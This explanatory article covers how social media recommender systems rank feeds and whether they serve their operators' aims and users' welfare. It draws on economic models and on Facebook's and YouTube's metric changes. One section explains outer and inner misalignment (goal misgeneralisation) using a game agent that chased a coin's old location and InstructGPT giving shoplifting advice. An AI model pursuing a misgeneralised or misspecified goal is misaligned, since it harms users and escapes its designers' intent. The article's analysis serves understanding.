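# Whether social media recommendation algorithms do what their operators intend, and how to check

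## How a social media feed is ranked, and what its objective can mean

A social media feed is the sequence of posts or videos that a person sees on opening an app such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X or YouTube. On the large platforms, software called a recommender system chooses and orders these items separately for each user. The operator, the company that runs the platform, sets the recommender's goals. Until 2016, Twitter (now X) instead showed people posts that the accounts they followed had written or shared, in what most people call a chronological feed. Feeds held more posts than people read, so users mostly saw those near the top. Instagram reported that by 2016 its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023).

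People have since blamed recommendation algorithms for radicalising users, showing teenagers videos about eating disorders and being politically biased. Some critics assume that the software does exactly what its operator wants, and others that the operator has lost control of it. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how a feed is put together and what "objective" can mean in such a system.

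### From the whole platform to one screen

Operators keep many details private, but the general design is known. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs it from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and describes four stages: moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) lists the same four.

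During moderation, automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules, or flag them so that a later stage can rank them lower. Too many items remain to examine closely, so candidate generation cuts them to perhaps 500 that might plausibly interest the user. On YouTube, this step reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*. Where a feed consists mainly of followed accounts, the candidates are mostly what those accounts have posted since the user's last visit. For other feeds, the operator often selects candidates with a smaller version of the ranking model, which needs less computation. If the smaller model leaves out a post, the full model never scores it, even if it would have rated the post highly.

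To rank posts, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the user is to act on each candidate, for example by liking it, replying to it, sharing it or watching it to the end. These recorded actions are called engagement. Engineers train the model on past engagement to make its predictions accurate. In Narayanan's paraphrase, the model predicts from how users similar to this one engaged with posts similar to this one. Similarity is also based largely on behaviour, so two users are alike if they have engaged with similar sets of posts. Narayanan estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves over half a million interaction records. Single predictions are still poor. On most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts that the recommender shows them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The models are much better in the aggregate, at finding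 posts that will please a large group or a particular small one.

### The scoring formula

The model's output is a handful of probabilities for each post, and a feed needs a single order. The usual way to get from one to the other is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (ranking weight × predicted probability)

The sum runs over the kinds of reaction, and each kind's ranking weight is a number for how much the operator values it. X (2026) gives the same formula in the public documentation of its "For You" feed.

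Suppose a recommender is ranking two posts for a user, using only the chances of a like and a reply. Post A, a holiday photo, has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B, a complaint about cyclists, has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with both weights at 1 | Score with replies weighted 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
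| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37 |
| Post B | 4% | 3% | 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 | 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.85 |

With equal weights, the photograph ranks first. If a reply counts for 27 likes, the ratio in the weights Twitter published in 2023, the complaint scores more than twice as high as the photograph, even though the posts, the user and the predictions are the same. The order flips once a reply counts for more than three likes, so raising the reply weight from 2 to 4 would reverse these two posts, but raising it from 4 to 27 would not change their order. Only the ratios between weights affect the order, because doubling every weight doubles every score.

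Weights can also be negative. Thorburn and colleagues report that Instagram counts a click on "See Fewer Posts Like This" against a post. X does the same with predicted blocks, mutes and reports. Even a rare reaction can change the order if its weight is large enough. If the complaint about cyclists also had a 0.5% chance of drawing a report, and reports carried a weight of −100, its score would fall by 0.5 to 0.35, just below the photograph's.

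Operators sometimes set the weights by hand and sometimes tune them automatically to raise a measure outside the formula, such as retention, the rate at which users keep coming back. Some operators give different users different weights. Operators also have to keep adjusting the weights. For example, if a designer makes the like button bigger, more people press it, and a like is then weaker evidence of how much someone valued the post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms change their weights frequently, so a published table of them soon goes out of date.

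The plain sum of reactions is a fair simplification. YouTube ranks mainly by expected watch time, counting a video the user doesn't click as zero. Most formulas also contain terms unrelated to the user's reactions. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces an illustrative formula that gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 3, a share 10 and expected viewing time 4. It also gives negative weights to the probability that the post comes from a fake account (−6), is low-quality news (−7) or is clickbait (−10). Brown calls the positive terms the core ranking algorithm, and the full algorithm includes the penalties. No real platform maximises engagement alone, and operators have lately been adding more signals of other kinds, but according to *Bonsai* (2025) most platforms still rank chiefly by predicted engagement.

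The formula scores each post by itself, so the top ten could all concern the same political dispute. Re-ranking then separates similar posts. Instagram's Explore page penalises successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with a cap on how many similar videos may appear in a given stretch. Some platforms also filter posts at this point; X makes a last check for spam and violent material after scoring. The platform then adds advertisements to the feed, which a separate recommender often selects. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that this second recommender may have a different objective from the one that picks the posts.

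### Behaviour as evidence of what people want

Ranking software predicts engagement as a proxy, a measurable substitute for goals that are hard to measure. An operator may care about advertising revenue, satisfied users who return, and perhaps civic purposes too. Narayanan observes that these goals are of little use to software choosing a post for one person at one moment, because nobody can measure how much that single choice contributes to them. Engagement can be measured immediately for every post.

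Engagement is used as a proxy for both the operator's success and what users want, which are easy to confuse. On the operator's success, Cunningham (2023) argues in *Ranking by Engagement* that platform leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to increase it. Using engagement to measure what users want relies on the economic idea of revealed preference, which treats people's choices as evidence of what they want. By this standard, a user who watches videos of street fights to the end wants videos of street fights. A stated preference is what the user says when asked, for instance in a survey, "do you want to see more of this?", and the same user may well say no.

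Neither engagement nor survey answers are clearly the true measure of what users want. Cunningham reports that engineers often argue that engagement reveals users' preferences and that judging quality on their behalf is paternalistic. This argument has some merit, since people can give survey answers they think are respectable. But people may also do things they wish they didn't. Brown draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which are wants, and second-order desires, which are wants about what to want. An addict who is trying to stop wants the drug and also wants not to want it, but a record of the addict's behaviour would show only the first desire. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, accordingly asks researchers to distinguish between behaviour (what people do), preference (what they want)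 and value (the longer commitments they identify with). Surveys are an imperfect measure of values too, as a hurried answer may reflect a passing mood.

The choice between these standards matters for any test of a feed, because an operator's claim that its feed gives people "what they want" could be true by the first standard and false by the second.

### Five things that "objective" can mean

People speak of a recommender's objective in at least five senses:

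1. The operator's aim is what the people in charge want the recommender to achieve, such as profit, retention or satisfied users.
2. The stated goal is what the operator tells the public the recommender is for.
3. The coded objective is the formula that engineers build the recommender to maximise, with its weights and penalties.
4. The learned behaviour is what the trained system in fact ranks highly.
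5. The effect is the change that the feed causes in what users see, do, feel or believe.

Between each of these and the next there is room for something to go wrong.

An operator's stated goal can misrepresent its real aim by being false or vague. Suppose managers want longer sessions in order to sell more advertising. It would be false to announce that the feed exists to bring friends together, and "it shows what matters to you" would be so vague that hardly any formula could contradict it. A milder version of this gap seems to be common. Cunningham describes a split between the nominal and the real reasons for platforms' policies. Operators often limit offensive material because it troubles advertisers, regulators or their own consciences, but prefer to justify the limits by what users want.

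The coded objective can differ from the stated goal because the formula is poor. For example, an operator might promise posts that people will be glad to have read, and its engineers might give replies a high weight because they think people discuss what they value. If people mostly reply to quarrel, the formula doesn't serve the stated goal, even though the software computes exactly what the engineers wrote. However, the engineers may have written the formula to serve the managers' aim rather than the publicly stated goal. A formula that fails to serve the stated goal can therefore still do what the managers want, and outsiders can't tell this from an honest mistake by looking at the feed.

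A model's learned behaviour can differ from its coded objective even when the formula is sound. Suppose the formula rewards the chance that a viewer will finish a video, and the best creators in the training data happened to use large captions. The model learns to rate captioned videos highly, although the captions were a sign of good videos, not what made them good. Then everyone adds captions, including people whose videos nobody finishes, and for a while the feed fills with bad captioned videos.

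A feed's learned behaviour can have unforeseen effects. For example, a feed may correctly predict that keen amateur runners will watch marathon videos, and show them many. Some of these runners may then compare their own times with the ones on screen, lose heart and stop running, even though every earlier stage worked as intended. Narayanan regards many effects of social media as joint products of the algorithm and human behaviour, much as a traffic jam results from both roads and drivers, which makes them hard to infer from the code. An effect also depends on the baseline, the alternative used for comparison. Saying that a feed makes people angrier means that they would be calmer with another feed (perhaps a chronological one) or with none, and the answer can vary with the alternative chosen.

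So whether a feed does what its operator intends can depend on whether "intends" refers to the operator's aim, its stated goal or its ranking formula. Suppose an operator wants retention, tells the public that it wants satisfied users, and ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted replies and viewing time. If the model predicts well, and users come back more often but say they are less happy with what they see, the feed achieves the operator's aim but fails its stated goal. An engineer who compares the formula with the rankings will find no fault.

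An engagement-ranked feed can improve retention while showing users political posts they don't prefer. Cunningham reports that in experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently show higher long-run retention than users with chronological ones. Yet *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that an engagement-based algorithm selected for them. The operator may also have no single intention to compare the feed with. According to Cunningham, individual teams often have targets for short-term engagement, because it is easier to measure, while their leaders care about retention.

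Each level needs different evidence. An internal memo is evidence of the operator's aim, and published code is evidence of the coded objective. Researchers can study the learned behaviour by running accounts and recording what the platform recommends to them. Measuring the feed's effect generally requires an experiment in which some users get a different feed. Evidence about one level supports a conclusion about another only with further argument.

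### Badly specified goals and badly learned ones

Research on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them, makes some of the same distinctions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) separates the ideal objective that designers have in mind, the design objective they use to build the system, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. These are roughly the operator's aim, the coded objective and the learned behaviour described above. A mismatch between the ideal and design objectives is a badly specified goal, or "outer misalignment", while a mismatch between the design and revealed objectives is a badly learned goal, called "inner misalignment" or goal misgeneralisation. The standard illustration, repeated in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is a game-playing program that researchers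 trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program went to the old spot instead. The captions in the hypothetical above correspond to that old spot.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, apply the three levels to social media. They suggest that a platform's ideal would "presumably" be to maximise engagement without radicalising anyone, and that the formula leaves out the condition about radicalisation. The qualifier matters because outsiders seldom know the operator's aim. If the operator were indifferent to radicalisation, the formula would be harmful but not misspecified. Rudner and Toner acknowledge that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm if its designer is malicious or indifferent. The three levels concern designers and their systems, and extend only as far as the system's behaviour, so they leave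 out both the goal a company states publicly and the system's effects on people.

Shah and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" only for systems that remain competent while pursuing the wrong goal. If a recommender's predictions become random for speakers of a small language, it has stopped working for them, and the term doesn't apply. A recommender that reliably finds captioned videos, whether or not anyone finishes them, comes closer to the definition. The system doesn't have to contain any representation of a goal, let alone a desire, to meet it.

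The two faults can occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, and they can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Shah and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. It may have learned to be informative when answering harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so the ratings may have favoured such answers. Shah and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right. Similarly, a feed may be full of quarrels because the weight on replies is too high, or because the model overestimates how many replies a quarrel will draw. To find out which, an investigator would need the weights, the predictions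 and a record of what users then did.

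## Why maximising engagement can leave users worse off

A recommender can predict engagement accurately, rank posts exactly as its formula specifies, and still leave its users worse off. This happens when pursuing the coded objective harms users' welfare, which is possible even if the operator intends no harm.

### Optimising a proxy

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. One reason is that engagement only partly reflects a post's value to the user, so selecting for it also favours other things that raise it, such as a cliffhanger or an irritating claim. The cookery video that people watch longest is probably a good one if it was chosen from ten, but if it was chosen from ten million, it may well be one that hides the finished dish until the last second. The harder a system searches for high scores, the more it finds items whose scores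 overstate their value, especially if very large overstatements are not very rare.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) illustrates this with a simulated recommender that asks its user, over 100 rounds, whether they want more or less of some quality. Addiction to earlier content biases the user's answers, which then shape the next recommendation. The paper links the resulting failure to occasional extreme gaps between the measure and the goal, but treats the simulation as suggestive, not as proof that real feeds behave this way. Because the failure occurs when the recommender relies on answers, replacing clicks with answers would not by itself remove the problem.

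Content creators can also exploit a proxy. *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (2024) recounts that when search engines ranked web pages by how well their text matched a query, page owners wrote text to match queries. Keeping the proxy secret doesn't work for long against many clever page owners, and the paper discusses choosing a simple proxy that they have little power over.

The time users spend on a feed can be a misleading measure of how much it benefits them. Suppose that the time a user spends on one post would be worth 2 points if they spent it on something else, such as sleeping or talking to a flatmate. Feed A offers 10 posts worth 3 points each, after which the user stops. Feed B's posts are worth 1 point each, but the user finds it hard to stop and views 40. Compared with doing something else, Feed A leaves the user 10 points better off, while Feed B takes four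 times as long and leaves them 40 points worse off.

| | Posts viewed | Value of each post | Value of the same time elsewhere | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 10 | 3 | 2 | 10 × (3 − 2) = +10 |
| Feed B | 40 | 1 | 2 | 40 × (1 − 2) = −40 |

An operator that tested both feeds and compared time spent would choose B. It would also choose B if it could measure the value of every post but ignored what users gave up to see them, because B's posts total 40 points and A's total 30.

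### A user with an impulsive and a reflective side

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how an operator could leave users worse off by maximising engagement, even if it cares only about their welfare. The operator in the paper's model can see only how long users stay. The paper compares it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

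The user has an impulsive side, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective side, which looks ahead. The model takes the reflective side's preferences as what the user really wants. Three numbers describe the content:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective side, for as long as that side is interested.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side still has something to gain from another.
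- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive side, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A fourth number, *W*, is what the user's time would be worth elsewhere. While the reflective side is interested, the user gains *v* − *W* per item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that the items are worth nothing to the user, who nevertheless keeps going for as long as each one hooks the impulsive side. That adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs the user *W*. So:

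expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The operator observes only session length. The user's reflective side also decides whether to open the app, and keeps the user away if it expects a net loss.

Feed A fits the model with *v* = 3, *W* = 2, *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0. Suppose the operator now makes the content steadily more moreish and changes nothing else:

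| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | +8 |
| 0.8 | 14 | +2 |
| 0.83 (exactly 5/6) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (19 if the user came) | 0 (−8 if the user came) |

Each increase in *p* up to 5/6 looks to the operator like an improvement, but beyond that point the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the longest sessions always occur at the point where the user gains nothing from visiting. If the operator had instead lengthened sessions to 14 items by raising *q*, with *p* still at zero, the user's benefit would have been +14 instead of +2. The average session length is the same in both cases, so the operator can't use it to tell which has happened. The same ambiguity would affect a browser extension that reordered the feed from records of behaviour alone, even if a disinterested outsider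 ran it.

Moreish items may also be more valuable, so moreishness isn't always bad. If *v* rose with *p* in the example, as 3 + 0.8*p*, the user would do best at *p* = 0.5, with a net benefit of 12. Engagement and welfare would rise together up to that point, but beyond it engagement would keep rising while welfare fell. Sessions would still be longest at a *p* of about 0.9, where the net benefit would have fallen to zero.

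When the feed that maximises engagement differs from the one that is best for the user, the engaging feed must be more moreish, or hold the reflective side's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. The second can happen even to someone with perfect self-control. Suppose a person wants to mend a dripping tap, and *W* is again 2. Two short videos worth 7 points each would be enough, for a net benefit of 10. So would a ten-part series worth 2.5 points per part, but for a net benefit of only 5. A system that maximises viewing would recommend the series.

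Engagement is a good guide when no item is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value, since sessions can then be long only if the user has more to gain. Kleinberg and colleagues put a limit on the error. If *p* never exceeds α, and *v* always stays within β of a typical value *v*₀, the most engaging feed falls short of the best one by at most:

2β × (session length on the best feed) + α(*v*₀ + β)/(1 − α)

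With *v*₀ = 3, α = 0.05, β = 0.1 and a best session of 10 items, the loss is at most about 2.2 points, out of a possible 10 or so. The paper compares such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. It suggests that operators survey users or insert breaks into the feed to find out whether a real feed is more like salad or potato chips. If many users leave as soon as they reach a break, the content is probably moreish.

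The model concerns how long people stay, while *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models which item they choose. Each item has an enrichment value and a temptation value, and the user picks the item with the highest weighted average of the two. Simply recommending the most enriching items can fail, because people may not choose them. For example, one of the paper's authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later.

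Suppose a user gives enrichment a weight of 0.4 and temptation 0.6, and has another app full of short clips within reach.

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips on the other app | 3 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Documentary | 10 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Drama | 7 | 6 | 6.4 |

If the platform recommends the documentary, the user leaves to watch clips and gets an enrichment of 3. If it recommends the drama, the user watches it and gets 7. For a student putting off exam revision, the best recommendation may be something dull, or nothing. Anwar and colleagues estimate both values by combining people's choices with their ratings, assuming that people reflect more when rating than when choosing. Their method beat the alternatives in simulations and on a set of film ratings. They think it suits YouTube or Netflix better than X or Instagram, where users consume a post almost as soon as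 it appears.

### Users with unusual tastes

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always pick the best option on offer, so self-control plays no part. Even so, a platform that maximises engagement may never offer some of them what they would like most.

In each round, the platform shows two items, and the user picks one or does something else. Popular items have the same average value for everyone. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few fans and are mildly unpleasant to everyone else. If 5% of users are fans, for example, a niche item is worth 19 to a fan and −1 to anyone else, which averages to zero. Doing something else is also worth zero on average, and every option's value varies randomly from round to round. The platform can identify the fans only by showing niche items and recording what people choose.

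The main result is that if fans are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by showing everyone popular items for ever, because engagement counts every pick equally. If popular items have an average value of 1 and the platform offers two of them, a user picks something in 84% of rounds. If the platform replaces one with a niche item, the figure drops to 76% for most users and rises to nearly 100% for fans. However much fans love the item, the platform gains at most 16 percentage points of engagement from each of them, which can't make up for the loss among everyone else when fans are rare. The fan's own benefit has no such limit, and in the 5% example it rises about tenfold, from 1.9 per round to 19.

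To fix this, Besbes and colleagues propose starting every user with one popular and one niche item. After each choice, the platform updates its estimate of the chance that this user is a fan, and it switches to popular items only if the estimate falls below its starting value. The platform doesn't need to measure how much users enjoy the items. If it values engagement in the next round at 99% of engagement now, this policy reduces total engagement by 0.12% and raises average user welfare by 53.4%. A platform that valued only current engagement would lose 10.6% of its engagement and raise welfare by 29.3%. In simulations where the platform didn't know how tastes were distributed, a simpler policy with a fixed trial period also raised welfare substantially and reduced engagement only slightly when strong niche tastes were rare and the platform placed a high value on future engagement.

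The size of the welfare gain depends heavily on the main analysis's assumption that niche tastes are more intense the rarer they are, which keeps the average gain per user about the same however few fans there are. If rare tastes were no stronger than common ones, the gain would shrink with the number of fans. The model also has only one niche, whereas a large platform has thousands and can't try each of them on every user. However, real recommenders can predict a new user's tastes from those of similar people, so they need fewer trials.

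### Whether dissatisfied users leave

Operators reply that they have a reason to keep users happy, because unhappy users leave. In February 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified in a Los Angeles trial over whether the company had designed Instagram to addict children. He asked why people who feel they are having a bad experience would "keep using the product" (Michigan Public, *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*, 2026). A week earlier Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had told the court that decisions that profit the company but harm users are bad for the company in the long run (Fortune, 2026). If this is right, an operator that tracks retention over months will notice and correct the mistakes it makes by relying on session length.

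The model with the impulsive and reflective sides partly supports this reply. A user who foresaw a net loss of 40 would never open feed B. Users also differ in how much their time elsewhere is worth. In the table of rising moreishness, a user whose time is worth 2.5 elsewhere would leave once *p* passed 0.67, while one whose time is worth 2 would stay until 0.83. The operator would have fewer users, but those who remained would have longer sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend watching for this combination, and an operator that maximised the number of visitors would have reason to make its content less moreish. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) describes another case that supports the reply. In its model, people use a platform more often when its recommendations are good enough and drift away when they aren't, and prolonged use depletes their interest. An operator that wants lasting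 engagement should therefore sometimes suggest that users take a break.

Some platform data also suggest that some kinds of engagement predict retention better than others. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that saving items and engaging deeply with varied content were among the best predictors of long-term retention. Shallow browsing of many items was often a misleading sign, after adjusting for how much people had been shown. But users also came back sooner after sessions of more than 20 minutes, with a median gap about 2.7 hours shorter than after shorter sessions. These are correlations, and a quick return could come from satisfaction or from habit.

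Even when users judge their own interests perfectly, the fact that they stay shows only that a feed is better than their alternatives. The user in the table gets a benefit of 2 instead of 10 at a moreishness of 0.8, and keeps coming back. The niche fan who has never seen a niche item also keeps coming back. An operator could even aim for the point just before people give up. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) presents a simulator meant mainly to reduce addiction, but notes that a company could use it to schedule videos so that adult users stay without burning out.

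Habit weakens the operators' reply further. The two-sided model assumes that people can estimate what a visit will be worth, and that using an app today doesn't change how much they want it tomorrow. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that tested both self-control and habit in about 2,000 American adults. One group received $2.50 for each hour its members cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Use fell by 56 minutes a day over the three paid weeks. Six weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 12 minutes a day below the control group's, which suggests that use had been partly habitual. Another group received a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Nobody had to use it, but 89% did, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day. This suggests that many people had trouble limiting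 their use without help.

The economists estimate from these results that people would use social media 31% less if they had no self-control problems. Their original paper, also called *Digital Addiction* (2022), adds that people pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. People therefore can't be relied on to avoid a feed that will do them more harm than good.

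Habit could keep people using Feed B. Suppose a regular user has become so restless without it that other activities feel worth only 0.5 points instead of 2. Opening B now seems 20 points better than staying away, so the user returns every day and the operator records excellent retention. Without the habit, the user would have been 40 points better off.

However, habit need not be harmful. Allcott and colleagues point out that it can reflect learning or investment that benefits the user, and that people can overuse something and still gain from it overall. They estimate the annual loss from overuse in the United States at about $20 billion, whereas estimates of consumers' gains from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. Their participants were volunteers recruited through Facebook advertisements. The experiment measured use of whole apps, so it can't show how much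 of the overuse came from the ranking.

Friends can keep people on a platform even when they have no habit and foresee all the effects of using it. If leaving feed B meant missing invitations and jokes worth 50 points, a sensible person would stay and accept the loss of 40. Everyone might prefer that B didn't exist, but nobody would gain by leaving alone. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues call this a product market trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). They tested for it by asking more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Some answers could lead to real offers, which gave the students a reason to be truthful.

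Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report the average answers from users of each app:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted if other participants on campus were also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants on campus, themselves included, to leave | $24 | $6 |

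Among these students, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the app on campus. A platform that looked only at whether they stayed would still conclude that they valued it. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they preferred a world without the app, so the exact shares are uncertain. Those who preferred a world without it most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for staying. Students share a campus, so they are likely to feel more social pressure to stay than most adults do.

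Other research finds that users gain a great deal. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025), nearly 20,000 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X valued each platform at $78 to $101 a month on average. Direct connections to other people accounted for between 8.1% and 23.7% of that value. However, these are prices for leaving a platform while everyone else stays, and the same measure makes TikTok look valuable to the students. A mass departure would be a better test, but *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) notes that large coordinated moves are rare. It studies one exception, the move from Twitter to Bluesky, in which many users only partially left Twitter.

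## What operators wanted, and what happened when they changed the objective

An operator that learns its feed leaves users worse off can change the formula. The sacrifices its managers then make or refuse to make are some of the best evidence of what they want. Facebook and YouTube have each replaced the main quantity their recommenders were designed to maximize. Outsiders know far more about Facebook's reasons because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed a large set of internal documents in 2021. Most of what they know about YouTube's reasons comes from the company.

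### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the managers of Facebook's main feed, the News Feed, would change their goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than contact with others, and wrote that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

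*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a motive that the company publicised less, its staff's fear that users might eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people were writing fewer posts of their own. The two motives were compatible. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

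Facebook's staff had a little over a month to turn "meaningful" into numbers, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the leaked documents. They asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also ran experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after getting such feedback. So the weights reflected both what users valued and what would make them post more. Many users put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a bare reshare still earned five times as many points as a like:

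| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or similar units. The company then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. (Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different points for event replies.) Engineers set the order of posts in the News Feed to earn as many points as possible.

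A comment's points did not depend on what it said. A five-word insult from a stranger earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes at full value. In 2018 BuzzFeed published a list of things that white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. If all the comments were between strangers and long enough to count as significant, they alone earned 144,000 points. An angry emoji counted as much as a loving one. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that someone who took the extra step of choosing an emoji had been more emotionally affected by the post than someone who only liked it.

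By the company's commercial measures, the change mostly worked. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day, although they spent less time there. Metz describes an internal note from November 2019 that recorded gains in daily users and revenue during 2018. Unlike the tests, the note also recorded a gain in time spent, which it measured as time looking at the News Feed.

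Facebook also tested whether the change had improved well-being, as Zuckerberg had promised. It surveyed 100,000 people and compared those who had the new ranking with a group who had gone without it for six months. General well-being was the same in both groups, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). Another 2018 comparison found that the number of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. Repeated surveys that summer found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. People can come to dislike a feed for reasons unrelated to its ranking, so the two comparisons are better evidence of what the formula did. They suggest the change did very little for users on average. However, ranking changes rarely affect a measure as broad as well-being enough for a test to detect.

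In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and that the same was true for 13 other publishers. The researcher wrote that the financial incentives Facebook's algorithms created did not "appear to be aligned with our mission". Other staff reported that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In April 2019 Facebook researchers relayed complaints from European political parties, including a Polish party whose media team estimated that the change had increased the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. The estimate has no comparison group, and parties have a reason to blame a platform for their own attacks. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing since long before such platforms existed.

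The company responded to some problems faster than others. In April 2018 its staff found that the new metric was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September Facebook had adopted a mixture with more video in 11 countries. Facebook didn't reduce a term called "downstream MSI" for posts on civic and health topics until the spring of 2020. This term raised a post's rank if the model expected people to comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares, and early tests had shown that weakening the term reduced the spread of false content.

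Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending that change to other topics. In an April 2020 memo, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but "wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook cut the angry emoji from 5 points to 1.5, and then to zero in late 2020. Before proposing the last cut, employees discussed with communications staff whether zero or half a point would be easier to defend publicly. In August 2021, the company announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

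The contrast in speed suggests that the managers cared more about retention than about outrage. It isn't conclusive, because a fall in daily users appears in the company's figures within days, whereas researchers had to work out whether a formula was making politics nastier.

### YouTube's changes of metric

YouTube also found that its recommender was optimising for the wrong thing. The company had thought a click was good evidence that a viewer would be satisfied, according to a post on its official blog by Cristos Goodrow, who spent over a decade building the recommender. In 2011 it realised that viewers were clicking on videos that turned out not to be what they expected. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might open one video after another and find only fans talking about the match in their bedrooms.

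In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its ranking, and views immediately fell by 20%. Cunningham and colleagues report that retention rose in the long run. The managers accepted the fall in views, so they weren't simply maximising clicks. They could have wanted either satisfied viewers or longer sessions, since more watch time would serve both.

Watch time had its own flaw, because it included viewing that people did not value. Goodrow describes staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking a sample of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people answer such surveys, so engineers trained a model to predict the rating each viewer would have given. They check its accuracy against real answers kept out of the training data. Two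 YouTube employees told Arab News that the aim was to prevent the bad feelings that come from watching hours of uninspired programmes.

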